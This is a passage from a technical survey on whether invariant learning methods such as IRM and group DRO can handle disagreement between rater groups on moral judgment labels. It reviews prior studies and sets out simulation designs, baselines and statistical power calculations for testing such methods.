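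Other methods don't always beat ERM, even on tests with harmful shortcuts. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) used Colored MNIST and two collections of photographs with misleading backgrounds or other cues, and several established methods did worse than ERM. Its own method beat ERM by 6.6 points on Colored MNIST and by 38.9 and 49.5 points on the two photograph collections, but it also used a few unlabelled examples from the new domain. With moral data, such examples would help only if the new population had its own cases to judge.

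### Changing inputs and changing verdicts

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in every DomainBed dataset except Colored MNIST, the domain affects how the images look but probably not which label is correct for a given image. A sketch of a dog looks different from a photograph of one, but the correct label for both is "dog". Sener and Koltun rely on the same fact when they say that a single model could solve all the datasets in their benchmarks. ERM can look for that model directly, and the theory predicts roughly a tie with IRM when only the inputs change.

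When rater groups judge the same cases, the inputs are identical and only the labelling rule can change. ERM's strong record in DomainBed is therefore weak evidence about moral labels. IRM's success on Colored MNIST doesn't show that it would work on moral labels either, because the digit had the same relation to the label in every domain and only the colour's relation changed. In moral judgment data, the relation between the relevant facts and the label may differ between groups. In the earlier example, 80% of one group and 40% of the other call it wrong to get a job for a relative, so any single prediction is at least 20 points off for at least one group, whichever method produced it.

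## What has been tried on moral labels and other labels that depend on the rater

Nobody seems to have applied IRM, V-REx or group DRO to groups of raters, whether the labels are moral verdicts or ratings of toxicity or offensiveness. Several experiments are similar, but each changes the problem in an important way. In most research on labels that depend on the rater, the goal is to predict or remove the differences between raters, not to find a pattern that holds in every group.

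### IRM on toxicity labels

*Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning* trained IRM on comments from news sites, using environments that differed in what the comments were about. In each environment, half of the comments were toxic and half were about one identity group, such as Muslims. In the two training environments, 80% and 90% of the comments were either both toxic and about that group or neither, compared with only 10% in the test environment. The paper used both ERM and IRM to train linear classifiers on a pretrained model's embeddings of the comments.

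| Identity | ERM, familiar data (%) | IRM, familiar data (%) | ERM, reversed data (%) | IRM, reversed data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 85.3 | 80.6 | 48.2 | 58.1 |
| Muslim | 84.7 | 81.1 | 48.6 | 57.0 |
| LGBTQ | 84.4 | 78.7 | 55.7 | 60.5 |
| Neurodiverse | 83.0 | 80.3 | 63.0 | 62.5 |

The paper estimates that a classifier that ignored the identity would be right 80% of the time, so IRM recovered at most about a third of what ERM had lost. IRM's mistakes were also more evenly spread. The average gap in error rates between comments that were about black people and comments that weren't fell from 49.6 points with ERM to 29.8 with IRM. But the researchers chose the settings partly by accuracy on the reversed data, which nobody would have for a new population.

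They then looked for the feature IRM was using, and their best candidate was comment length. They represented each comment either by the sum of its word vectors, which grows with length, or by their average, which doesn't. With sums, IRM reached 62.3% accuracy on the reversed data. With averages, it fell to 50% on both kinds of data, no better than guessing. This isn't conclusive. Averages are also much smaller numbers than sums, and both classifiers penalized large weights, so the information in the words may simply have been harder to use. If length is the explanation, IRM found a feature that was stable in all three environments but has nothing to do with why a comment is toxic. The paper notes that this feature would probably work less well on Twitter, which limits comment length.

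For rater groups, this experiment is encouraging only up to a point, because it changed the mix of comments and not the raters.

The nearest work on distributionally robust optimization is less closely related. *Learning from Noisy Labels via Conditional Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) uses labels from several annotators and guards against errors in the estimated probability of the true label given those labels. It assumes that each example has one true label, so if two groups disagree about a moral case, at least one of them is wrong by assumption.

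### Moral text from several corpora

Researchers have done more work on recognizing moral concerns in text. Raters mark whether a post expresses care, fairness, loyalty, authority or purity, or a corresponding vice such as harm or betrayal. These labels aren't verdicts, since two raters can agree that a post appeals to authority even if only one of them approves of it.

*A Data Fusion Framework for Multi-Domain Morality Learning* (Guo, Mokhberian and Lerman, 2023) combines four such datasets. Its model has a BERT encoder, a classifier for the moral concerns and a second classifier that predicts which dataset a text came from. Training adjusts the encoder to make the second classifier fail, which pushes the feature distributions of the datasets closer together. Another loss term keeps the encoder's output close to that of ordinary BERT, because the encoder could otherwise hide which dataset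 a text came from by discarding most of the text's content.

This is a stricter requirement than IRM's, which lets the distribution of features differ. Guo and colleagues' datasets differ greatly in how common each concern is. For example, tweets about COVID-19 mostly express care or harm. Guo and colleagues therefore also weighted the loss so that rare labels counted for more.

The table shows F1 scores (1 is perfect) when the model trained on three of the datasets and predicted the fourth.

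| Test dataset | BERT on pooled data | With aligned features | With alignment and weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets on protests and other topics | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Tweets by members of Congress | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Tweets about COVID-19 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| News articles | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.21 |

Across all 28 combinations of training and test data that were tested, alignment raised the average score by only about 0.03 over plain pooling, and the weighting added another 0.06. The 0.03 may overstate the benefit of alignment, because the aligned model also trained on unlabelled text from the test dataset and the BERT baseline didn't. Guo and colleagues didn't test BERT with the weighting alone, which might have achieved most of the improvement more simply. A method that just compares texts with lists of moral words, without any training, scored 0.38 on the first dataset, higher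 than BERT on pooled data.

Weighting also changes what the output means, so a moral model trained this way could no longer be used to estimate what share of people would call an act wrong. In one test, the weighted model found 97% of the 36 posts that expressed authority, but only 12% of the posts it marked did, which implies that it marked about 290 of the 370 posts. The F1 score for authority still rose from 0.16 to 0.21.

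The datasets differ in topics, raters and instructions. For example, trained annotators labelled the tweets in the first dataset, while 557 crowdworkers highlighted passages in the news articles. The results therefore don't show whether alignment corrected for differences between the raters or between the texts.

Guo and colleagues suggest treating each annotator as a separate domain in future work. If the annotators label the same texts, alignment would do nothing, because even before alignment the second classifier could not tell from a text who labelled it. Their moral classifier also takes the dataset name as an input, so with annotators as domains it could learn a separate rule for each person instead of one invariant rule.

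In most other studies of moral text across domains, a new domain is a new topic or a new kind of text. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023) notes that an earlier study by Liscio and colleagues used the seven topics of one Twitter collection as its domains. The 2023 paper applies a trained model to short moral scenarios, online arguments and 292,000 rules of thumb about behaviour, so the texts and the raters again change together.

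### Each rater as a domain

*Crowdsourcing Learning as Domain Adaptation*, by Zhang and colleagues, treats each annotator as a domain. The annotators marked names in news articles, and they had much the same texts. The paper interprets the task through a 2019 definition by Zhao and colleagues, in which a domain is a pair $\langle\mathcal{D},f\rangle$ of a distribution of texts $\mathcal{D}$ and a function $f$ that assigns a label to each text. The paper's own definition merges the two into one joint distribution of texts and labels. Domain adaptation usually deals with changes in $\mathcal{D}$, but here $\mathcal{D}$ stays roughly the same and $f$ varies, as it does for rater groups in a shared-item design.

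Their model represents each annotator with a learned vector. A small network uses this vector to generate the weights of extra layers inside BERT, whose own weights stay fixed, so the same sentence gets a different representation for each annotator. The goal of IRM would be a representation that needs no such adjustments.

This only makes sense if annotators follow consistent rules of their own. To check, Zhang and colleagues trained a model on 85% of the annotations and predicted the rest. Its F1 score was 77.1 out of 100, compared with 68.2 for a model that ignored who made each annotation, so much of the disagreement was predictable. The same test would be useful for moral labels before anyone tries IRM on them. If the past verdicts of a rater or group don't help predict new ones, the differences are probably noise.

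To predict an expert's annotations, the annotator-aware model uses the average of the annotators' vectors. This method proved fairly robust to bad annotators. Removing the ten people who agreed least with the experts raised the pooled model's F1 score from 74.4 to 76.7, but the annotator-aware model's only from 78.0 to 78.2. The large gain from adding expert labels for 1% of the sentences may be harder to repeat, because the researchers picked the most informative sentences.

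The approach also worked on a task with much noisier labels. *Identifying Chinese Opinion Expressions with Extremely-Noisy Crowdsourcing Annotations* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) used labels from 70 students, who marked the words that expressed an opinion in posts about COVID-19. On average, a student's annotations scored only 42 against the experts'. The model trained on the students' annotations scored 53.9, and one trained on expert annotations scored 57.1. No real person has the average vector, so the model is never trained on it. Adding artificial in-between annotators, made by mixing pairs of students who had labelled the same sentence, raised the score to 54.6.

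Both tasks have experts who can settle the right answer, and the average annotator approximated their answers well. For moral verdicts, however, an average rater represents average opinion. That could be a sensible first guess about a new population, but if only one of two groups holds a prejudice, the average would keep half of it, as ERM with equal weights does.

### Predicting the disagreement

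A model meant to describe raters does not need to combine their labels. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2022) use a shared representation of the text and a separate output layer for each annotator. A researcher can then take a majority vote over the predicted labels. *Everyone's Voice Matters* (Wan, Kim and Kang, 2023) reports that this did as well as or better than taking the majority before training. But each output layer has to learn from one person's labels, and UniMoral's raters judged between seven and thirty dilemmas each, which is far too few.

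Learning a vector for each rater takes less data because raters share the rest of the model. *You Are What You Annotate* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested two kinds of vector on eight datasets, none of them about moral judgment. The model learns one kind directly for each rater and computes the other by averaging vectors that represent the labels the rater gave to other texts. In both cases, the weight the model gives the vector depends on the text.

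One sentence in their data describes older people facing open discrimination. On a scale from −2 (negative) to 2 (positive), four raters scored it −1, 0, −2 and −2. A model given only the text predicted −1 for all four. With both kinds of vector, it predicted −1, 0, −1 and −2.

The table gives accuracy using BERT on the five datasets with more than 50 raters. Results labeled "with vectors" are for the best of three versions.

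| Task | Known raters, text only (%) | Known raters, with vectors (%) | New raters, text only (%) | New raters, with vectors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 75.1 | 76.7 | 74.9 | 74.2 |
| Emotions | 63.0 | 70.0 | 62.9 | 62.0 |
| Humour | 54.3 | 58.2 | 54.3 | 53.5 |
| Sentence inference | 40.8 | 44.4 | 40.8 | 40.8 |
| Sentiment | 47.1 | 64.6 | 43.9 | 40.8 |

The vectors always helped with known raters, by up to 17.5 points, but never noticeably with new raters, even though picking the best of three versions favours the vectors. Deng and colleagues correctly describe the loss on new raters as minimal for most tasks, but the result also means that what the model learned about individuals through the vectors did not carry over to new raters. A model of moral judgments with a vector for each rater group would have the same problem with a country that was not in its training data.

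The average of label vectors is simpler than it looks when there are only two labels. If a rater has called a share $s$ of cases "wrong", the average is

$$s\,v_{\text{wrong}}+(1-s)\,v_{\text{acceptable}},$$

so the only thing it records about the rater is how severe they are. It works like the group intercepts described earlier, except that its influence can vary with the text. The hate speech dataset has two labels, and when Deng and colleagues plotted these averages, they saw a spectrum of raters and suggested that it might reflect political beliefs. But with two labels the averages must all lie on one line, whatever the raters believe.

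Models that use what people report about themselves can at least be applied to people who have not yet judged any cases. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) predicts how offensive a person will find a text from their demographic traits and their answers to a survey. It reports a 22% improvement over its baseline in predicting individual ratings. Using only a rater's race, opinion of toxic content and use of social media worked about as well as using all their demographic traits. The 2025 model mentioned at the start, which is built around raters' demographic traits, is a more recent version of this idea. Answers to UniMoral's value questionnaires are also available before a person has judged any cases.

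Wan and colleagues include moral data, but their model predicts how much the raters disagree, not what each rater says. In one dataset, five people chose the less ethical of two unrelated actions. If four agree and one doesn't, the measure of disagreement is one fifth. Adding the raters' demographic traits to the text improved the predictions. Wan and colleagues then replaced the real traits with 28 invented combinations of gender and ethnicity. If the predicted disagreement hardly changes across these combinations, they consider the text itself controversial. If it changes a lot, they attribute the disagreement to who rated the text. This would be a convenient way to find cases whose verdicts depend on the rater group, but it relies on the model's predictions for invented raters, which nobody checked by asking real people with those traits.

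### Choosing one group's labels

Another option is to decide that one group is right. For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) collected six toxicity ratings for each of 6,822 posts about groups such as Muslims, women and Black people. Three ratings came from members of the group the post was about and three from other people. The two sides disagreed on 27.5% of the posts. Outsiders called posts toxic more often than group members did, except for posts targeting Asian people, where outsiders were more lenient. With three raters on each side, some of this disagreement is bound to be chance.

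Suvarna and colleagues treat the members' labels as correct in both training and testing, and their models matched members' ratings better than existing moderation tools did. They chose this group because its members know best what is hurtful to them, a reason IRM could never have found in the labels. Something similar might work for a moral case like the landlord who turns away a Roma family, since Roma raters know what such a refusal means. In a quarrel between two friends, both sides are affected, so someone would still have to choose whose labels to treat as correct.

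### Removing inconsistent labels

In *Noise Audits Improve Moral Foundation Classification*, Mokhberian, Hopp and colleagues (2022) treated much of the disagreement between raters as noise and removed it. They compared two ways of choosing what to delete, using tweets, news articles and Reddit comments that people had labelled for moral concerns.

The first method deletes whole texts whose labels are most mixed, as measured by entropy. If a share $P_j$ of a text's labels is of type $j$, the entropy is $-\sum_j P_j\log P_j$, which is zero when every label is the same. However, raters could often give a text several labels. If all raters marked a tweet as expressing both harm and cheating, its entropy would be 0.69, even though they agreed completely. This problem doesn't arise for verdicts of "wrong" or "acceptable", where the method would delete the most evenly divided cases first.

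The other method deletes individual labels that don't fit the text. Let $a$ be a text's average distance from other texts with the same label, and $b$ its average distance from texts with the closest other label. The label's silhouette coefficient is

$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)},$$

and the method deletes the labels with the lowest values.

Deleting labels this way improved accuracy on all three datasets, while deleting labels at random didn't. Deleting mixed texts helped clearly only on the tweets. In the news dataset, only one person had highlighted many of the passages, so those passages had zero entropy even if that person had made a mistake.

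These improvements are hard to interpret because Mokhberian and colleagues filtered the data before splitting it into training and test sets. The test set therefore lost its difficult texts too, and some of its correct answers may have changed. A fair comparison would require training on filtered labels and testing on unfiltered ones.

With only two possible verdicts, the silhouette method gives the two verdicts on a case exactly opposite scores, however many people gave each one. Suppose a case is at an average distance of 1.0 from the cases labelled "wrong" and 1.2 from those labelled "acceptable". Then every "wrong" label on it scores $0.2/1.2\approx0.17$, and every "acceptable" label scores $-0.17$. The method could therefore delete the majority's verdict on a case if the case resembles others that most people judged differently. If one person condemned slaveholding when everybody else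 accepted it, that person's label would be an early candidate for deletion. Mokhberian and colleagues recognize the danger that filtering removes the labels of particular groups, and suggest deleting in a way that keeps the groups balanced.

### One contested case under each approach

The earlier example, in which 80% of group 1 and 40% of group 2 say it is wrong to get a job for a relative, shows most clearly how much these approaches differ. The example again assumes that the groups are equally large, judge the same cases and agree about everything else. The predictions in the table come from the methods' formulas, not from experiments.

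| Approach | Predicted share who say "wrong" |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training on the pooled labels | 60% |
| Aligning the features of the two groups | 60% |
| IRMv1 or V-REx with a very strong penalty | 50% |
| Group DRO | 50% |
| A vector or output for each group | 80% for group 1, 40% for group 2 |
| The average of the two groups' vectors | About 62% |
| Treating one group's labels as correct | 80% or 40%, depending on the group |
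| Predicting disagreement | No verdict, but 40% dissent from the majority |
| Deleting the most divided cases | A guess based on similar cases |
| Deleting labels with low silhouettes | Near 0% or 100%, if every ill-fitting label goes |

The 62% assumes that the vector affects the log-odds linearly, so that averaging the vectors averages the two groups' log-odds.

It is no accident that IRMv1 and V-REx agree. With cross-entropy, the error for a score $f$ and a verdict $y$ is $\log(1+e^f)-yf$. When both groups judge the same cases, the first part is the same for both, and the difference between their average errors is

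$$R^1-R^2=-\mathbb{E}\big[d(X)\,f(X)\big],$$

where $d$ is again the difference between the groups' probabilities of saying "wrong". V-REx with a very strong penalty forces this to zero, and so does IRMv1, as shown earlier. Both then choose the solution with the lowest total error, so they end up with the same model. They came apart in the example about harm and anger because the groups there had different data and the error was squared. Someone who compares the two methods on a dataset like UniMoral should therefore expect differences only from weaker penalties or from the details of training.

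Group DRO also gives 50% here, because the larger of the two errors is lowest there. But it can't give a group a negative weight, which matters when the groups share a prejudice. In the earlier example, both groups are prejudiced against foreigners, but group 2 only half as much as group 1. IRMv1 and V-REx remove the prejudice entirely, while group DRO gives group 2's verdicts, which keep half of group 1's prejudice.

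## Testing the model on a population left out of training

A convincing test of whether IRM's penalty helps with moral verdicts would start with a simulation in which the researcher plants a bias and so knows the right answer. It would then use real rater groups, leaving one out of training at a time. Researchers have published plenty of guidance on scoring models when raters disagree, but the predictions here about how IRM will behave come from the earlier derivations.

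### Fixing the aim

Agreement with a new population's verdicts is a good measure of how well a model predicts them, but not of whether it has removed a bias that the population shares, because agreement rewards the bias. Suppose that the population calls certain acts wrong 55% of the time when the person acting has a foreign name and 45% of the time otherwise, and that half of the cases use foreign names. A model that copies the prejudice can match 55% of the verdicts. A model that ignores the name, as the researcher wanted, can match only 50%.

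A better test of bias removal is to swap only the name in each case and measure how much the predicted share of "wrong" verdicts changes. This test requires no labels. Neither it nor the test on the left-out population measures whether a verdict is true.

*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) argues that researchers should evaluate language models against different groups of annotators instead of a single ground truth. For moral verdicts, researchers would score each population separately and describe each score as agreement with that population. Before training, they should write down the aim, the score and the smallest gain that would matter, since a model that fails on one score may look like a success on another.

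### Planting a bias and an insight

The simulation needs cases whose true shares of "wrong" verdicts are known. A researcher could create them as follows:

1. Train an ordinary model on the pooled real labels. Treat its predicted share of "wrong" for each case as the rule that every simulated group follows, and keep the cases with shares between 10% and 90%.
2. Put a name into every case, choosing a foreign one for a random half.
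3. Give five simulated groups a prejudice of different strengths. Raise the shares for foreign names and lower those for other names by the same amount, so that the gaps between them are 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 percentage points.
4. Draw verdicts from these shares, train ERM and IRM on them, and swap the names in new cases to measure the gap that each model has learned.

With plenty of data, ERM should learn the average gap of 10 points, and IRMv1 with a strong penalty should learn almost no gap. Several groups need to hold the prejudice, at different strengths, because ERM averages over the groups. If one group in five had a 10-point gap and the others had none, ERM would learn a gap of 2 points, which leaves little for the penalty to remove.

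Two variations test the earlier derivations. If all five groups have the same gap, IRM should keep it in full. If the prejudice adds condemnation for foreign names without lowering it for others, IRMv1 should overcorrect and favour people with foreign names, provided that raters would otherwise condemn most of these cases.

The researcher should also vary how often the cue appears, as Grunenwald and colleagues did with the actors' names they planted in film reviews. When 10% of the reviews contained a planted name, IRM was most accurate with $\lambda=10$. When 25% did, it was most accurate with $\lambda$ between 25 and 50, and $\lambda=50$ reduced the accuracy lost to misleading names from 29.1 points to 11.5. A penalty strength that removes a common cue may therefore be wrong for a rare one.

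Next, the researcher should plant a morally relevant distinction by replacing the name in each case with a sentence about whether the person affected could refuse. The two versions of the sentence should be the same length so that the model can't use length as a clue. The groups respond to this sentence with the same gaps as before, from 0 to 20 points.

IRM should remove the effect of consent as well as the effect of the name, since the labels have the same pattern for both. If it removes only the effect of the name, the difference must come from something other than the group labels, such as how the pretrained encoder represents the two cues. If it removes both, the method is working as designed, and losing the effect of consent is a drawback of that design.

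A failure in the simulation is more informative than a success, because the simulated groups follow a rule that a model of the same kind can learn and differ only in their response to one cue. Real groups will differ in many ways at once.

### Leaving out a real population

With UniMoral, a researcher could hide the labels of one language, such as Hindi, train on the other five and test on the hidden one, then repeat this for each language. The hidden labels must not influence the penalty strength, when training stops or any other training decision. One way to make these decisions is to use the leave-one-out validation described earlier within the five training languages.

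With 20 settings, this takes 100 training runs to choose a setting and one more to train the final model, so each method needs 101 runs per hidden language, or 606 for all six. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated both the search for settings and the training, because one method can beat another by chance in the search. Three repetitions would bring the total to 1,818 runs per method, which is feasible if the encoder stays frozen and only a final layer is trained.

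If the aim is to remove a bias that all the training groups share, this validation rule will favour models that keep it. The researcher could instead use the planted cues, for example by choosing the weakest penalty that removes nine tenths of a planted gap, averaged over several cue frequencies, and fixing that choice before looking at the hidden labels.

The test also needs dilemmas that the model did not see in training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz gave each domain of one digit dataset its own digits, because they considered using the same digits in training and testing a leak of test data. UniMoral has the same problem, since speakers of all six languages judge the same dilemmas. A model that has seen verdicts on a dilemma from five languages can repeat their average for the sixth, and its score will then measure how similar the populations are rather than what the model has learned about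 wrongness. One solution is to divide the 488 dilemmas into five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, though this takes five times as many runs.

### What to compare IRM with

Each comparison method rules out one alternative explanation for a gain. All of them should be tuned over the same number of settings and with the same validation rule.

| Comparison | What explains the gain if this method does as well as IRM |
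|---|---|
| ERM with equal group weights | Nothing that requires a penalty |
| ERM with group intercepts | Allowing for severity differences |
| Group DRO | Extra attention to the group with the highest error |
| A rater-specific model that uses the average rater for new people | Separating raters' individual habits from what they share |
| IRM on shuffled groups | A general effect of the penalty, such as less memorization |

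The comparison with group intercepts matters for datasets in which raters judge one act at a time. In UniMoral, raters choose between two actions, and the chosen action counts as acceptable and the other as wrong, so every group judges exactly half of the actions wrong. When the groups also judge the same dilemmas, ERM gives each group the same intercept, and the comparison adds nothing.

The most direct test of whether the groups matter is to reassign raters to groups at random, keep the group sizes the same and train IRM again. Each rater's verdicts must stay together, as they do when Prabhakaran and colleagues shuffle raters' demographic profiles to test for group differences. If IRM does equally well when trained on the shuffled groups, the real groups gave it no useful information.

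In research on toxic comments, *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) added layers for demographic groups to a model of individual annotators and compared it with a version that used random groups. The real groups did not improve predictions significantly. Although IRM is meant to ignore group differences rather than capture them, it too can benefit from the groups only if they carry information about the labels.

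Shuffling the rater groups once isn't enough, because random groups differ by chance. With 19 shuffles, real groups that matter no more than random ones would come out best only one time in 20. Some shuffled versions should also use the penalty strength chosen for the real groups. If the researcher tuned the penalty separately for every shuffle, validation might select a very weak one, which would make the shuffled models nearly the same as ERM.

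### What to report

Accuracy on the held-out population is more informative when reported separately for cases where the training groups agree and cases where they disagree, because theory predicts that IRM will differ from ERM mainly where they disagree. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) lists studies that scored models separately on examples with different levels of agreement, or against individual annotators. The researcher should sort the cases using only the training groups' labels. If the held-out population's labels were also used, accuracy on the agreed cases would be too high.

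With three labels per group, the difference between two evenly split groups has a standard error of 41 percentage points on a single dilemma. Pooling 30 dilemmas of the same kind, such as those about duties to relatives, reduces this to 7.5 points. A researcher using UniMoral can therefore compare groups on kinds of dilemma but not on single dilemmas.

Contested cases also limit how high accuracy can go. If 60% of people call an act wrong, no model can match more than 60% of their verdicts, and a prediction of 51% scores as well as one of 60%. *LeWiDi-2025*, a shared task on learning from disagreement, therefore has two parts. As *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) explains, participants predict the distribution of labels for each item in the first part and each annotator's label in the second. According to *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (2025), the first part is scored on some datasets by Manhattan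 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between predicted and actual shares.

The Manhattan distance is misleading when few people have judged each case. Suppose that 60% of a population would call an act wrong and that three of its members judge it. A model that correctly predicts 60% has an expected distance of 0.46 from the observed shares, while a model that predicts 67% has an expected distance of 0.42. The wrong prediction scores better because 67% is the most common result with three raters. Cross-entropy on individual verdicts doesn't have this problem, since its expected value is lowest when the model predicts the true share.

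*Architectural Sweet Spots for Modeling Human Label Variation* (2023) scores the model on each annotator's labels separately, then averages the scores so that people who supplied many labels don't dominate. In UniMoral, this would reduce the combined weight of the 29 or so busiest raters in each language from 60% to 26%.

The researcher should check calibration next. This means sorting the hidden group's verdicts into bins by the model's predicted share of condemning verdicts, then comparing the predicted and actual shares in each bin. With 900 verdicts in ten equal bins, each actual share has a standard error of up to 5.3 points. If the actual shares are higher than predicted throughout, the hidden group is probably just stricter than the training groups. If they are higher for some kinds of case and lower for others, the group's labelling rule is different.

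It is also useful to measure the share of contested cases that the model puts between 45% and 55%. A high share could mean that people really are evenly divided or that the penalty has pushed the predictions toward 50%. To help tell these apart, the researcher can take ERM's prediction for each of these cases and count how many of the hidden group's verdicts agree with it. An evenly divided population would produce agreement of about 50%. If agreement were 75%, the text would contain information about the verdicts that IRM discarded.

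The researcher should also report the penalty on new cases from the training groups next to its value on the training cases, and calculate both from separate halves of the raters.

Some of the model's apparent errors will be the raters' errors. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) distinguishes what an annotator believes the right label to be from how reliably the annotator expresses that belief. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), which deals with arguments that leave a premise unstated, proposes a metric that uses this distinction. The metric checks whether a model's errors fall on votes that are unusual for the annotator who cast them, since those votes are the most likely to be slips. Applying it to moral verdicts would require a fairly long record of each rater's votes, and a principled change of mind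 about one kind of case would also look like a slip.

### How many verdicts

Suppose that a model matches 75% of 900 test verdicts. If the verdicts are independent, the standard error of this figure is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75\times0.25}{900}}\approx0.014,$$

or 1.4 percentage points. If another model with the same accuracy makes unrelated errors, the difference between the two has a standard error of 2.0 points. A one-point gain for IRM would then be only half a standard error and could easily be chance.

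Testing both models on the same verdicts makes the comparison more precise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends taking the difference between the two models' scores on each question and using the variance of these differences:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(s_A-s_B)}{n}}.$$

For moral verdicts, the difference is 1 if only the first model is right, −1 if only the second is right and 0 otherwise. Its variance is roughly the share of verdicts on which the models' predictions differ. The table shows how much data a researcher needs for an 80% chance of detecting a one-point gain at the usual 5% significance level.

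| Comparison | Standard error with 900 verdicts (points) | Verdicts needed for a one-point gain |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 2.0 | 29,400 |
| Paired, predictions differ on 20% | 1.5 | 15,700 |
| Paired, predictions differ on 10% | 1.1 | 7,800 |
| Paired, predictions differ on 4% | 0.7 | 3,100 |

Pairing helps a great deal, but 900 verdicts are too few in every row. If the predictions differ on 10% of verdicts, 900 verdicts are enough to detect a gain of about three points. *evalci* (2026) describes software that does such calculations for language models and accounts for some questions being hard for both models.

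These figures still assume that the verdicts are independent, and they aren't when one person supplies many of them. Miller adds the covariance between scores in the same cluster to the variance. If each rater gives $m$ verdicts and the scores on any two of them have a correlation of $\rho$, this multiplies the variance by

$$1+(m-1)\rho.$$

With 30 verdicts per rater and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is 2.45. The 900 verdicts are equivalent to about 370 independent ones, and the standard error of the 75% figure rises from 1.4 to 2.3 points. Verdicts on the same case also form a cluster. Miller found that the standard error on a set of mathematics questions in many languages rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points when he treated all translations of a question as one cluster. A researcher who pools results over UniMoral's six languages should likewise treat all versions of a dilemma as one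 cluster.

A researcher can account for cases and raters together by repeatedly drawing both at random from the test data, with replacement, and recomputing the difference between the models each time. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in simulations based on real ratings. One artificial model gave answers sampled from the human raters, and the other gave answers sampled the same way but with 30% changed at random. With 5,000 ratings from DICES, the p-value for accuracy was 0.019 when they drew raters separately for each conversation and 0.045 when they kept the same raters across conversations, so ignoring who the raters are makes a difference look more certain than it is.

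Pandita and colleagues also found that accuracy against the most common label is an insensitive score. When they changed 20% of the answers and kept the same raters across conversations, even 50,000 ratings did not give a significant difference in accuracy on DICES. Comparing the shares of each label gave a significant difference with 2,500 ratings, 100 for each conversation. This is another reason to judge IRM by predicted label shares as well as by accuracy.

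Researchers disagree about whether to collect more items or more ratings per item. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, found that even five to ten ratings per item are often too few, and that up to 100 can be the best use of a fixed budget. By contrast, *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found in its data that studies with one rating per document gave more stable rankings than studies with two ratings per document and half as many documents.

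The two results are compatible if the scores measure different things. For measuring average accuracy on individual verdicts, 900 cases with one verdict each are better than 300 cases with three, because the larger set represents more of the cases the model might be given. Estimating the share of people who condemn a particular act requires many verdicts on that act. When opinion is evenly split, the standard error of the estimate is 29 percentage points with three raters and 5 with 100. A moral test set could therefore combine many cases judged by a few people each with perhaps 50 contested cases judged by 100 people each. The contested cases would show whether predictions near 50% are right.

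Making several comparisons also raises the chance of a false positive. *evalci* offers several corrections for this, including Holm's method. If the researcher compares IRM with five other methods, Holm's method requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.01, instead of 0.05, to count as significant. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes a single test of whether any of several models differ, which gives the same result as Miller's paired test when there are only two models.

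### How many populations

More verdicts from the same populations can't show that a gain will carry over to new populations. Suppose six languages are each left out of training in turn, and IRM's gains over ERM on them are 3, 2, 1, 0.5, 0.5 and −1 points. The average gain is one point, but its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.4 to 2.4. Even this interval is probably too narrow, because any two of the comparisons share four of their five training languages and so aren't independent.

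Counting wins doesn't help much either. If neither method were really better and the comparisons were independent, one of them would win in all six languages 3% of the time and in at least five of them 22% of the time. With only five populations, one method would win in all of them by chance more than 5% of the time.

The number of populations limits the precision, however large each one is. If IRM's true gain varies between populations with a standard deviation of two points, the average gain over six populations has a standard error of at least 0.8 points. An 80% chance of detecting an average gain of one point would require at least 32 populations. D3CODE covers 21 countries, and UniMoral covers six languages. With so few, it is better to report the result for each population and describe the experiment as a set of case studies. A small average gain would be weak evidence for IRM, but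 a large gain in a population known to lack a particular bias would be worth following up.

### Diagnosing the results

Several failures produce similar accuracy figures but need different fixes. The table lists what a researcher might see, the most likely cause and what to do next.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| IRM and ERM give the same predictions at every $\lambda$ | The groups have the same labelling rule and the same cases, or the split is no better than random | Test the split by shuffling raters, then try another trait or add cases specific to each group |
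| All predictions move towards 50% as $\lambda$ rises | The penalty is reacting to chance differences, or the groups disagree in many independent ways | Lower $\lambda$, collect more labels or merge similar groups |
| Only contested cases move to 50% | The groups' labelling rules differ on those cases | Report that IRM found no invariant verdict, and model the groups separately if the aim is prediction |
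| The effect of a planted name changes direction | The groups with the prejudice are also stricter overall | Add group intercepts and repeat the simulation |
| The effect of a cue grows with $\lambda$ | IRMv1 has found a solution that violates the exact constraint | Compare the groups' actual shares at each predicted value, and try a version of IRM with one classifier per group |
| The penalty is near zero on training cases but not on new ones | The network has memorized its training data | Stop training earlier, freeze the encoder and train on individual labels |
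| The penalty is low on new cases, but the hidden group's results are poor | There are too few groups to expose every shortcut, or the hidden group has a different labelling rule | Fit a new classifier to the frozen representation, and look for a training group in which the suspected cue works the other way |
| Predictions for the hidden group are too low or too high throughout | The group differs in severity | Estimate an intercept from about 100 of its verdicts, and exclude these from the test |
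| IRM does equally well on shuffled groups | The penalty helps in a way that has nothing to do with the groups | Give ERM other protection against memorization and compare again |
| IRM gains in one population only | Chance, or a bias that this population lacks | Swap the suspected cue in the test cases, and repeat the test on a similar population |
| A planted bias and a planted insight both disappear | IRM is working as designed | Find grounds other than the labels for deciding which group differences to remove |

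## What agreement across populations shows about moral truth

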